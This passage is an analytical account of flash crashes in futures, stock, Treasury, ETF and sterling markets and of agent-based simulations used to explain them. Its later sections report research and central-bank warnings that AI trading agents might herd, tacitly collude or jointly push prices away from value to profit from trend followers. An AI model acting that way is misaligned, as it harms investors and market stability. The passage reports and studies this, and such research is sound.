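Sarao's plea established that he broke the law, but not how much he contributed to the crash. According to the civil court order summarised in CFTC (2016), his orders contributed to an imbalance in the order book, which contributed to a loss of liquidity, which contributed to the crash. Each of these claims could be true even if his own effect was tiny. The criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, described the imbalance as one cause "among other factors".

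Aldrich and colleagues tested the first link between the orders and the price. They reconstructed the E-mini order book at millisecond intervals, including orders that never traded. They found that an excess of sell orders, of the kind Sarao would have created, grew in the hour before the crash. But these orders were far from the current price, and on the days they examined, imbalances that deep in the book had little or no effect on later prices.

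They concluded that Sarao was probably not a necessary cause of the crash, and that he could not have foreseen it even if he was. They found the official account of the large sell order sufficient to explain the crash. The order sizes also support this conclusion. Sarao's orders totaled $200 million, about a twentieth of the fund's $4.1 billion, and he intended to cancel them, while the fund intended to complete its sale.

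But the analysis cannot rule out Sarao as a cause. Some firms' programs may have been monitoring imbalances deep in the order book, and the firms have not published their code. If his orders led those programs to withdraw, his effect could have been much larger than the size of his orders suggests.

### Looking for a first event

The crash in the futures market was most likely a component interaction accident under the rule that separates failed parts from failed interactions. The fund's program sold as instructed, the high-frequency traders followed their usual pattern, and the CME said that its controls "operated as designed". Sarao broke the rules, but it is doubtful that the crash would have been averted without him.

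The stock market is a harder case. Computer systems at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) sent out prices late. Min and Borch report that the exchange's direct data feed, which firms pay for, was late by only 0.008 seconds on average, while the prices it sent to the public feed were more than 20 seconds late for several stocks. The delay was a component failure, but whether it caused much of the damage depends on how many firms stopped trading because of it.

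A linear account of the crash has to choose a first event, and the remedy depends on which one it chooses. If the sell order started the crash, brokers should refuse to run programs that have no price limit. If Sarao's spoofing did, regulators should catch spoofers sooner, and if the NYSE's late data did, the exchange needs faster systems. The evidence best supports the order, and a price limit on that program might well have prevented the crash that afternoon. But a linear account doesn't explain why the market was in a state where selling 1.3% of a day's volume could end with shares trading at a penny.

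In an epidemiological account, the latent conditions included the thin order book, the stub quotes and the lack of common rules for halting trading across exchanges. The CME's five-second pause worked as a defence, but slower trading on the NYSE did not, partly because orders could go elsewhere. After the crash, the CME recommended closing such gaps with the same price limits and short pauses on every market, an end to stub quotes, and fixed rules for cancelling obviously mistaken trades. Regulators later strengthened the automatic halts.

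This was good advice. But on 6 May some of the defences did more than let the hazard through. They made the crash worse.

### A normal accident

Min and Borch argue that the crash was a normal accident in Perrow's sense. They conducted 189 interviews with people across the trading industry and compared what they learned with the official record.

The market had the interactive complexity that Perrow described. US shares traded on 13 exchanges and more than 40 other venues, and thousands of participants followed different strategies. Each trading program might obey simple rules, but nobody could predict what the programs would do together. The market was also tightly coupled. Programs reacted to the order book and to each other in millionths of a second, and price changes in Chicago reached exchanges in New Jersey within milliseconds, which left no time for a person to step in.

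Min and Borch consider the closest parallel in Perrow's work to be two hostile military warning systems, each monitoring the other and ready to respond. Perrow mostly treated a system's environment as things like weather or falling rocks, whereas a trading program's environment consists mainly of other trading programs.

Perrow refused to call the 2008 financial crisis a normal accident, because he blamed it on wrongdoing by financiers. By that reasoning, the Flash Crash would not be a normal accident either if Sarao were decisive. The evidence against Sarao's importance therefore also supports Min and Borch's classification of the crash as a normal accident.

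The classification gives a reason to expect crashes but doesn't predict when one will come or how bad it will be. Perrow's answer to the riskiest systems was to abandon them, and nobody seriously proposes to abandon electronic markets. The five-second pause also suggests that the coupling was easier to loosen than his theory implies, although its part in the recovery is uncertain. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of some SPY trades had been arriving later and later since the start of the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labeled as late, and the recovery began almost immediately. This was shortly after the CME's pause, so either or both could have brought traders back.

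### How careful firms can destabilise a market

If the market cannot be made safe as a whole, one alternative is to make each firm in it more reliable. Researchers on high-reliability organisations study groups that do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers. These groups share five habits. They look for small failures and report them, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the person with the most expertise decide, regardless of rank.

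Min and Borch found these habits at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that trades with machine-learning models. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both undersea cables that carried the firm's data from the United States. The trading program sat in the Chicago exchange's data centre and kept running normally, but staff in London could no longer watch it at full speed. The head of trading tried a slower monitoring tool, decided it was not good enough, and shut the program off. The firm stayed out of the market until the connection returned about 12 hours later.

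This response was sensible for a single firm, though slow. It took almost 30 minutes, while Knight Capital's entire loss took only 45. Pausing protects a firm, but it also removes the firm's buy orders and leaves fewer buyers for everyone else. On 6 May, many firms stopped trading at about the same time, for good reasons. Some had programs that paused when the direct and public data feeds disagreed, which happened that day because of delays at the NYSE. Others had limits that reduced trading when prices moved too fast.

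The agencies' staff concluded that the data-feed pauses did not play a dominant role, but Min and Borch cite later research, including work by Aldrich and colleagues, that gives the feed problems more weight.

Stop-loss orders show how the danger builds up. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level, and other traders can't see it until then. Suppose ten firms hold a share priced at $100, with stop-loss orders at $99, $98, and so on down to $90. With a full order book, each firm's sale lowers the price by 80 cents. If a small shock takes the price to $99, the first firm sells and the price drops to $98.20. The selling then ends because the price is still above $98, where the second firm would sell.

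Now suppose that cautious firms have paused trading, which removes a third of the buy orders, so each sale lowers the price by $1.20. The first sale takes the price to $97.80, which triggers the second firm's order. That sale takes it to $96.60, which triggers the third. All ten firms sell, and the price ends at $87. The stop-loss orders and the shock are the same in both cases, but here the pauses raised the loop gain above 1.

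Min and Borch warn that reliability practices can have a paradoxical effect, because many careful firms respond to the same signal by leaving the market. Their remedy therefore also includes rules for the whole market. One option is to require market makers to keep trading when prices fall. The human "specialists" on the NYSE floor once had such a duty, and the few who remained in 2010 curbed some of the turmoil. In contrast, Min and Borch found that the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required market makers in derivatives to be present for only half of a normal trading day.

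A duty to keep trading may lead a firm that suspects its data is wrong to send out bad orders, so Min and Borch accept that market makers would still need the right to shut down in some situations. Regulators would have to decide which ones. This would be difficult because a firm has most reason to leave during a fast fall with conflicting data feeds, which is also when the market most needs it to stay.

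## Flash events in Treasury, currency and exchange-traded fund markets

After the 2010 crash, US regulators strengthened the automatic trading halts meant to stop a falling market. Three later flash events show how well halts work when markets are linked. In each, prices moved very sharply and mostly recovered within minutes. The events hit US government bonds in 2014, exchange-traded funds in 2015 and the pound in 2016. Official investigators attributed none of them to a single cause.

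### US Treasuries: twelve minutes without news

Treasuries are US government bonds. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, so the yield falls when the price rises. Traders measure yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

Just after 9:33 a.m. in New York on 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year Treasury was 2.02%. It fell to 1.86% over the next six minutes, then rose back to 1.99% in the five minutes after that. The fall of 16 basis points raised the bond's price by roughly 1.4%. This was a small move compared with the Flash Crash, but it happened in the world's most liquid government bond market, and no news explained it. Staff from five US authorities investigated it together and published their findings as the U.S. Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015).

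An hour earlier, at 8:30, weak retail sales figures had come out. Yields fell 11 basis points in 25 minutes, although past reactions suggested a fall of about 2. Between 9:30 and 9:45, waiting orders for the ten-year bond were down to about 20% of their usual amount for that time of day, while trading volume reached 6 to 10 times its average.

Most of the waiting orders came from bank dealers and principal trading firms. Bank dealers trade partly on behalf of clients, and people still make many of their decisions. Principal trading firms trade with their own money, almost entirely by program. That morning, the banks moved their buying and selling prices further apart and at moments offered almost no bonds for sale. The principal trading firms kept their prices close together but cut the quantities they were willing to trade. Each response was ordinary risk control, but together they left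 little for sale just as buyers arrived.

The principal trading firms also did much of the buying. The staff examined trades algorithm by algorithm and found that most of this buying added to positions the programs already held. It was therefore not explained by market-making programs buying back bonds they had sold during the rise to limit their exposure. One group of programs kept buying as the price rose while another group sold to it, and the firms' combined holdings hardly changed. The staff thought the sellers were probably an important reason why the price never jumped from one level to another without trades in between.

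Some of the apparent demand came from firms trading with themselves, which can happen when a firm runs several programs and one accepts an offer that another has posted. While prices were rising on 15 October, these self-trades made up 14.9% of trading in the ten-year bond, compared with 5.6% on the ordinary and volatile days that the staff used for comparison. They also accounted for almost a fifth of the surplus of buyer-initiated trades in that bond during the rise. Other traders' programs could have treated self-trades as real demand, but the staff could not establish whether they did.

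A display rule may have helped end the rally. Traders in the futures market can see only the ten best prices on each side of the order book. At about 9:39, the rising price brought several large sell orders in the 30-year contract into view, and prices began to fall. Traders had posted these orders earlier, and most never led to a trade. Programs may have reacted when the orders became visible, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

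The futures exchange had circuit breakers, which pause trading after an extreme move, but the electronic platforms for the bonds themselves did not. Yields recovered without any pause in trading, so the five-second pause in Chicago may not have caused the 2010 recovery.

### Exchange-traded funds: 1,278 halts

An exchange-traded fund, such as SPY, is a fund whose own shares trade all day. Market makers use arbitrage to keep its price close to the value of the shares it holds. They can do this only if they know what those shares are worth.

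On 24 August 2015, US share prices opened sharply lower after declines in US and foreign markets. SEC staff (2015), in *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*, found that more than 20% of S&P 500 companies and more than 40% of those in the technology-heavy NASDAQ-100 hit lows at least 10% below their previous close in the first 15 minutes. Many other shares had not started trading, so traders lacked some of the prices they used to value funds that held those shares.

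Suppose a fund was worth $100 at the previous close. Shares making up 60% of it have opened 5% down. The other 40% have not opened, and a market maker thinks they could be down by anything from nothing to 15%, which would make the fund worth between $91 and $97. The market maker cannot yet sell the unopened shares to offset a purchase of the fund, so it bids $91 to be safe. If those shares later open 5% down too, the fund was worth $95, and anyone who sold at $91 lost about 4% of its value even though every program and person acted sensibly.

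The main safeguard was the limit-up/limit-down rule, which US exchanges adopted after the Flash Crash. It bars trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes. There were 1,278 such halts on 24 August, totalling more than 100 hours of paused trading across securities. SEC chair Mary Jo White said that many of the affected securities were exchange-traded products and that some had traded far below the value of their holdings, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

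The bands had a clear benefit, since they would have prevented trades at a penny like those in Accenture in 2010. But the rule treats each security separately, which suits a single share hit by a mistyped order better than a fund that depends on hundreds of shares. A halt in one share removes part of the reference price of every fund that holds it. A halt in a fund stops bargain hunters from buying it and removes a tool that traders use to offset risk elsewhere. If the fund reopens before the shares it holds, market makers face the same uncertainty as before and the price can hit the band again. The exchanges also lacked a uniform approach, as National Law Review's *Research Note* (2016) pointed out.

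*Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) noted that the SEC staff's 88-page study contained little conjecture and no policy recommendations. Some readers found this unsatisfactory. Todd Rosenbluth, a fund analyst, called the study a record of what happened and warned that it could happen again (InvestmentNews, *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*). Daniel Gray of the SEC responded that the agency wanted to publish the data first and analyze it afterwards (Markets Media, *Aug. 24 Regulatory Review Continues*). In December 2017, the SEC published a study it had commissioned on how the halts affected linked options and futures, and its staff still described the findings as preliminary.

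### Sterling: a crash just after midnight

At 00:07 London time on 7 October 2016, the pound fell against the dollar by nearly 10% in about 40 seconds, or by about 9% on other measures. Most of the fall reversed within ten minutes. Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, reconstructed the event using data from one trading platform that handles 5% to 10% of trading between the two currencies.

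A minute before the crash, the platform's order book looked healthy, with £60 million of orders near the current price. At 00:07:00, sell orders began to outnumber buy orders, and by 00:07:17 there were almost no buy orders left. The book partly refilled after half a minute, emptied again, and began to recover properly at about 00:09:30.

Noss and his co-authors at the Bank of England asked whether the selling was heavy enough to explain the fall. They estimated from past trading that an imbalance of that size normally moves the exchange rate by 1.03% to 2.87%, depending on the assumptions. The pound fell 1.8% in the first 15 seconds, which was within that range and consistent with the arrival of one large sell order. The full fall was more than three times the highest estimate.

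Central bank staff convened through the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) carried out the official investigation. Their report, *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), blamed "a confluence of factors" and gave particular weight to the time of day and to "mechanistic amplifiers", especially option hedging. A bank that has sold options on the pound may owe its customers more as the pound falls. To offset this growing risk, it sells pounds, which pushes the price down further and requires more selling. Client orders triggered by the fall, such as stop-loss orders, have the same effect.

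This is a feedback loop, and its gain does not have to exceed 1 to do damage. Suppose that each 1% fall triggers enough selling to cause a further fall of g%. A first fall of s then leads to a total fall of

s + g·s + g²·s + … = s / (1 − g).

The gain is how much hedgers sell after a 1% fall, multiplied by how far each sale moves the price. Each sale moves the price further at night, when there are fewer buyers and some banks' staff have lower risk limits. If the pound first fell 1.8%, a gain of 0.2 would bring the total fall to 2.25%, and a gain of 0.8 would bring it to 9%. Nobody measured the actual gain, and these figures only show that a loop that dies out by itself can first multiply a shock fivefold.

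The estimate by Noss and colleagues helps to tell the two factors apart. It included every sell order observed on the platform, including those from hedgers. The price moved abnormally far for a given amount of selling, which points to missing buyers more than to extra sellers. The evidence is not conclusive, because the platform covered little of the market and heavy selling elsewhere could have moved its prices too.

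During the crash, a safeguard that automatically paused trading in sterling futures may have driven some buyers out of the currency market, which was still open. Some market makers are thought to use the futures price as a guide when they trade the currency itself, so they would have had reason to withdraw without it. Noss and colleagues found it difficult to say how much weight to give this explanation.

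### What "a confluence of factors" explains

The Treasury investigation also found no single cause, and summaries of its findings differed in emphasis. The law firm Proskauer titled its summary *Regulators Fail to Identify Cause of Abnormal US Treasury Trading* (2015). Treasury & Risk's *Banks Called Out for Treasuries Volatility* (2015) focused instead on banks that pulled out and fast traders who made things worse.

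A list of factors explains an event only if it shows how they affected each other and what would have changed without one of them. The account of the exchange-traded funds meets this standard best of the three, because the missing reference price gives a definite reason for the low bids. This reason could be tested by checking whether funds holding more stocks that had not opened traded at deeper discounts than similar funds whose stocks had opened.

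Sterling's fall is only partly explained. The existing account includes a plausible feedback loop and an estimate of how much of the fall the selling can account for, but no estimate of how much the futures pause added. Records from individual firms could settle that. If they show that most market makers cancelled their buy orders before the pause, the pause cannot have driven them away.

For Treasuries, the staff compared 15 October with 16 other days, four of them volatile. They ruled out several causes, since the mix of firms was normal and there were few stop-loss orders. But most of the remaining factors could be effects of the volatility as well as causes. Traders withdraw orders when prices jump, for example, which thins the order book. Some market participants suspected option hedging here too, because dealers had reportedly taken on positions that would force them to buy as prices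 rose. The staff had no data on options, interest-rate swaps or dealers' trades with their customers, so they could not check whether hedging had amplified the move.

An investigator using a linear accident model would have looked for a trigger. A large sell order could explain sterling's initial 1.8% fall. For Treasuries, the obvious candidate is an order for 3,000 futures contracts, worth $300 million, at 9:33:45. But yields had already been falling for 26 seconds, and orders of that size regularly pass without trouble. Because no trigger was found, a mistyped order or a firm in distress was an unlikely cause.

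An epidemiological analysis would also have produced a list of repairs. The bond platforms had no circuit breakers, some venues let firms choose whether to block self-trades, and exchanges handled halts differently. Someone could fix all of these latent conditions without knowing exactly what happened. It is harder to judge how often such conditions will coincide, because multiplying their separate probabilities can mislead, as it did with the two physicists' checks. Suppose a flash event needs four conditions, each present on one trading day in ten. If the conditions are independent, all four coincide about once in 40 years, but if the first raises the chance of each of the others to 50%, they coincide about three times a year.

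Market conditions tend to cause each other, because volatility makes traders withdraw, which makes prices more volatile. The BIS group described the sterling flash event as part of a series that was spreading to more markets.

### Trading agents that react alike

Central bankers now worry that AI agents could be a new source of such coincidences. If many firms use agents that respond in the same way to the same information, the agents could all sell at once. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that such agents could amplify volatility in a crisis. In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, added that they might collude and might threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

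Hall has raised the subject since at least May 2024, when he gave the speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, although herding was possible (Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The Bank's tone has since changed. In April 2026 it rejected the committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened, and said it was testing for herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June, Breeden went further and said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers read this as a possible shift after years of officials calling those rules sufficient (*Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*).

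The concern is mostly about the future. Breeden cited no flash event that AI agents had caused, and said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. In a survey published in October by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% with broad autonomy. These figures, reported in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), cover financial firms in general, so they are a poor guide to how much trading the agents do.

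The Treasury event gives some support to the worry about similarity among agents. Trading stayed continuous largely because the principal trading firms' programs disagreed, with some selling while others bought as the price rose. If the same model had run all the programs, the buyers might have found nobody to trade with. In that case, adding more agents would not make the market safer, even if each had performed well in its own tests.

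Breeden raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the whole market. This would avoid a problem seen in 2015 and 2016, when trading paused in one place but continued in others that depended on it. However, she proposed these measures for a meltdown caused by faulty AI models. Business Quarter reported that the Financial Policy Committee, in its November assessment, warned that the harm could come from agents all working as intended. Regulators would then have no faulty model to switch off, and would have to decide from prices and order books alone whether the agents were reacting to real news or to each other.

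## Simulating a market to find out why it crashed

Nobody can rerun 6 May 2010 without the large sell order, or 7 October 2016 without the pause in sterling futures. Trading records show what people and programs did, but not what they would have done if one element had been missing. Some researchers therefore build artificial markets from which they can remove an element. They usually use agent-based simulation, a computer model in which many simulated traders, called agents, follow their own rules and the researcher observes the overall outcome. *Agent based model of the E-Mini Future* (Hayes, Paddrik and colleagues, 2012) divides such a market into the participants, the mechanism that matches their orders, and the information that arrives from outside. Many of the agents follow a rule only a line or two long.

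### A crash with three kinds of trader

The investigator first defines the traders and their rules. Suppose that a contract costs $100 and that every 100 contracts sold lower the price by $1. Three kinds of trader take part:

- A large seller sells 200 contracts in the first minute.
- Trend followers sell 50 contracts for every $1 the price fell in the previous minute.
- Leveraged funds, which bought with borrowed money, must sell 300 contracts in the minute after the price reaches $97.

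The large seller takes the price to $98. In the second minute the trend followers sell 100 contracts, which takes it to $97. In the third they sell another 50 and the funds sell their 300, so the price drops to $93.50. The trend followers' selling then halves every minute, and the price settles at $90. If a crash is a fall of at least 5%, removing any one kind of trader prevents it:

| Traders present | Final price | Crash? |
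|---|---|---|
| All three | $90 | Yes |
| No large seller | $100 | No |
| No trend followers | $98 | No |
| No leveraged funds | $96 | No |

Each kind of trader was necessary for the crash, given the other two, but we can't use the table to divide the blame among them. The price fell by $10 in total. Removing the seller reduces the fall by $10, removing the trend followers reduces it by $8, and removing the funds reduces it by $6. These reductions add up to $24, which is more than the total fall.

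The simulated crash also depended on how much selling it took to lower the price. If it took 125 contracts to lower the price by $1, the price would fall by only $2.67 even with all three kinds of trader present, because it would never reach the level at which the funds must sell. The table does not show whether traders in a real market followed these rules.

Most research simulations include random orders, so the same market may crash in one run and not in the next. Researchers therefore run each version many times and compare how often it crashes. Before they add a suspected trigger, they should adjust the rules until the simulated prices resemble those of ordinary days, a step called calibration. Otherwise the simulated market may crash because it is always unstable, and not because of the trigger.

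### Simulating the 2010 crash

*An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500* (Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues, 2012) simulates a market of "zero-intelligence" traders, which place orders largely at random. The traders are divided into classes that differ in how fast they place orders and where in the order book they place them, and each class has a realistic share of the trading. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) traces the term "zero-intelligence" to work by Gode and Sunder in 1993, and explains that researchers use such traders to separate the effects of a market's structure from those of its participants' strategies. A crash in such a market can therefore be explained without assuming that any trader is clever.

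The experiments supported the leading explanation of the crash, that the large sell order triggered it. But *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2022), which later simulated the same market millisecond by millisecond, describes the match with the real crash as only rough.

Aldrich and colleagues, who had tested the case against Navinder Sarao, also built a simulation with three traders. One represents everybody except high-frequency traders and places orders at random. The other two are high-frequency traders. If the price drops by at least two ticks (the smallest price steps) over two periods, the high-frequency trader whose turn it is sells to every buyer at the best price and posts new orders one tick lower. The other can then do the same, and the pair can push the price down tick by tick while passing contracts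 back and forth. A rise sets off the same behaviour in reverse.

Each run covered about 17 minutes of trading, and a crash meant a price move of more than 5% within a minute. To represent the large order, the researchers raised the share of the ordinary trader's activity on the selling side from 50% to 54%. They ran each version 100 times:

| Chance that the ordinary trader acts next | Crashes, balanced orders | Crashes, extra selling |
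|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |

The extra selling made crashes more frequent in every row, which is consistent with the official account. But crashes were also common without it. At 70%, a crash in 11% of 17-minute runs would mean two or three crashes every trading day, far more than in a real market. Only the top row resembles ordinary days, and there the number of crashes in 100 runs rose from none to two with the order, which could be chance. The simulation is good evidence that fast traders could drive a price down without any news, but weak evidence about how much the large order mattered.

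### Flash episodes when some traders are faster

Kårvik, Noss and colleagues (2018), in *The deeds of speed*, a Bank of England working paper, calibrated their model more carefully. It simulates trading in sterling second by second over a 7.5-hour day. There are five traders:

- A fundamental trader buys when the price is below its estimate of the pound's value, and sells when it is above.
- A momentum trader follows recent price moves.
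- A noise trader buys and sells at random.
- Two market makers offer to trade less after sharp price moves, in case the other side knows something they don't.

The researchers adjusted five settings until the simulated prices had realistic volatility, extreme moves and patterns over time. In about half of 1,000 runs, every measure fell within the range estimated from real trading on 3 October 2016, four days before the sterling flash event.

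When all five traded at similar speeds, prices stayed stable, even though the rules of the momentum trader and the market makers could both make a fall worse. The researchers then let the momentum trader and one market maker trade more often than the others. With this change, a large random sale could start a flash episode. The fast market maker lowered its price and withdrew orders, the momentum trader sold into the fall, and each reaction made the other stronger until the slower fundamental trader arrived and bought.

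Speeding up only one of the two was not enough to produce large flash episodes, and neither was a large first move in price. This result is stronger than that of the three-trader example, because the same rules had been harmless at equal speeds. Here the danger comes from a difference in speed between traders, which inspecting any one trader's rules would not reveal.

Kårvik and colleagues also tested a circuit breaker that stopped trading for five minutes after an unusually large price move, and flash episodes became rarer. Part of this benefit came from the assumption that every trader could act equally often for five minutes after each halt, which gave slower buyers time to step in. The model also contains only one market, so it cannot show a halt driving buyers out of a linked market, as the pause in sterling futures may have done in 2016.

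### Crashes that spread between assets

Most earlier simulations of flash crashes contained a single asset, although the 2010 crash spread from futures to shares. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) simulates several assets, each with its own order book and with traders based on those of Paddrik and colleagues. It adds funds that have borrowed to buy overlapping sets of assets. When one asset falls, a fund that holds it may exceed its borrowing limit and have to sell. Its sales lower the prices of assets that other funds hold, and those funds may then have to sell too.

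Paulin and colleagues found that more overlap between funds' portfolios made the system more stable in some circumstances, contrary to what one might expect. When overlap was high, the speed of contagion did not rise or fall steadily with the number of assets each fund held. Their results also suggest that precautions may work better than intervention once a crash is spreading.

The model leaves out index futures and competing exchanges, both of which mattered in 2010. The researchers call these omissions conservative because including either one would add another route for contagion. But the simulation explores what could happen under certain conditions and does not reconstruct a particular day.

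### Automated advisers that sell together

Simulations from 2026 address the Bank of England's worry that similar AI agents could all sell at once. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated automated advisers that manage savings for many clients. Each client's agent forms views about 20 shares, checks the portfolio's risk every day and trades immediately. Agents built on the same AI model share part of their views. Half the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises, and 30% halve theirs after the client has lost 15%. The agents are equations, not language models, but Kohli used published measurements of real models to set how closely their views agree.

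Kohli found that when agents held 1% of the market, their own trading caused a five-day fall of more than 0.62% only 1% of the time. That threshold rose to 1.41% when they held 5% of the market and 2.16% when they held 15%. For the same share of the market, it was about one and a half to two times as large as with traditional automated advisers that had the same views but reviewed each client monthly.

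Replacing one dominant AI provider with several made almost no difference to these falls. Three changes to the automation together cut them by 63%: giving agents different settings for their risk rules, spreading their sales over several days, and limiting how much of the trading they do. This is because agents' views mostly move money from one share to another, while risk rules take money out of all shares at once. A market where every agent uses the same model may therefore be less dangerous than one where every agent uses the same risk limit.

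Concentration did matter when a provider's model was wrong. A false pessimistic signal lowered prices by 1.05% when it went to a provider serving 80% of agents, but by only 0.19% when it went to one of ten equal providers.

Kohli also derives the loop-gain formula that describes option hedging in sterling, but estimates a gain of only 0.06 even in a harsher version of the market where all agents had risk rules. A gain of that size would enlarge a fall by about 6%. This suggests that the agents caused most of the harm by reacting to the same volatility at the same time, and relatively little by reacting to each other's sales.

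### Traders that learn

The traders in the Bank of England model cannot change their rules when someone installs a circuit breaker. Kårvik and colleagues acknowledge that real traders might change theirs, which would make the test an unreliable guide. One response is to simulate traders that learn.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, trained simulated speculators by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards. The speculators, which had private information about an asset's value, learned to earn more than they would have under competition, without agreeing or communicating. One way they did this was to hold back their trading while prices looked normal and trade aggressively after an unusual price, which made it costly for any of them to stop holding back.

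Later work by Dou and Goldstein, summarised in Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, lets the speculators plan ahead. The market also contains investors who follow price trends and arbitrageurs with limited means. When trend following was strong, the speculators learned to jointly push the price away from its true value and then profit from the trend followers, again without communicating.

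The three-trader market is calm without its large seller, but here the speculators create the price move themselves, so an investigator has no outside trigger to remove. Removing the trend followers would also change what the speculators learn, so the investigator would have to retrain the remaining traders before comparing the market with and without trend followers.

A simulation can have agents that learn and still be unsuitable for finding the cause of a crash. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained three agents, an arbitrageur, a manipulator and a herd-follower, on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. The herd-follower had the most frequent but shortest spells of heavy losses, and the manipulator had the fewest but longest. The arbitrageur's returns were the most volatile, but its risk-adjusted returns were the steadiest.

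However, each trader learned alone from recorded prices that its own orders could not move, so "stress" in these results means a trader's own losses, not disturbance in the market. The results also come from one training run per version, and on two of the three currencies one version of the arbitrageur learned not to trade at all. Aldridge and colleagues suggest that regulators treat herding and manipulation differently, but they acknowledge that the design cannot show how one kind of trader affects another. That would require putting all three in the same market.

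### Language models as traders

Researchers have also put real language models into simulated markets. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes a market in which a large sell program lowered prices by 2.6%. The researchers then added traders run by the language model DeepSeek. These traders sold once their investors were losing money. The same sell program then caused a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 of these traders and in 94% of runs with 300.

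*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports the opposite effect under different conditions. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, prices moved steadily closer to fair value, because these models could tell when the price was wrong and traded to correct it. The two results are compatible. Similar agents pull the price back to the asset's value when they agree on what that value is, but push it further down when they all choose to sell at a loss. It is therefore hard to judge a market's stability from the number of similar agents without also knowing what they respond to.

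Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, significantly altered the size of price bubbles by changing the prompts given to language-model traders. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), markets of language models settled at the competitive price less reliably than markets of people, and behavior varied between model families. An investigator who wants to know what a particular firm's agents did would therefore need the same models and prompts. Investigators should also check that language models behave like human traders before using them as substitutes.

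### Different rules, same crash

The main objection to these simulations is that very different rules can produce the same price path. In the three-trader market, the price fell to $98, $97, $93.50 and $91.75 in successive minutes. One owner selling 200, 100, 350 and 175 contracts in those minutes would produce the same prices, even with no trend followers or leveraged funds in the market. A simulation that matches the price path therefore shows only that its rules could have caused the crash.

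Published simulations also have the problem that different models can produce similar crashes. Random traders, high-frequency traders who pass contracts back and forth, and nervous market makers can all produce something like a flash crash, and Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is not the only model that can. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) produced flash crashes with another set of rules for slow and fast traders.

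Platt and Gebbie (2016), in *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading*, tried to fit that last model to real data. They found that the setting for the number of fast traders was "degenerate", meaning that they could not determine its value from the data. Yet researchers had varied this setting to study how fast traders affect the frequency of crashes. Platt and Gebbie ask how such an experiment can support conclusions about a real market. Their follow-up, *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (2016), considers whether settings for the order book are easier to calibrate than settings for behaviour, and whether the models leave out important causes.

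Account-level records are the best answer to the objection, because they would immediately show whether the sales came from a single owner or from three kinds of trader. Kirilenko and colleagues had such records for the E-mini, so researchers can check whether each simulated group bought, sold and held contracts as its real counterpart did. This is a much harder test than matching prices. But the records show only what traders did on the days covered, so they would miss any rules in the traders' programs that weren't triggered on those days.

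Rival models can also make different predictions about other days. If trend followers and leveraged funds caused the crash in the example, a sale of 200 contracts by anyone would cause another crash. If a single owner caused it, the same sale by someone else would lower the price by only $2.

Aldrich and colleagues compare the 2010 crash with 9 August 2011, when the E-mini market was under similar stress and the exchange handled a record number of messages, but trading stayed orderly. A good model of the crash should also produce orderly trading when researchers give it the conditions of that day. Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014) used real order records to check warning signs they had found in simulation, and reported that such signs could reliably signal a likely flash crash about one minute ahead.

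Kohli's prediction test was less demanding. Kohli fitted an index on some simulated economies and tested it on others. The index, calculated from the first half of each economy's run, explained 56% of the variation in severe falls in the second half. But all 240 economies came from the same model, so the test cannot show that the model's rules are right.

Researchers can also report a range of outcomes. In *The Global Financial Markets*, Cliff and Northrop (2012) proposed national market simulators on the scale of weather forecasting, which would estimate the probabilities of different outcomes rather than predict individual prices. Kohli's replays of past crises show why ranges are useful. With agents holding 10% of the market, the 2020 crash would have been 8.58 percentage points deeper, give or take 1.12. For the 2018 fall, the estimate was 0.88 points, give or take 1.49, so the agents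 might have deepened the fall or slightly reduced it. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the crash rate with 800 traders run by Google's Gemini ranged from 0% to 100%.

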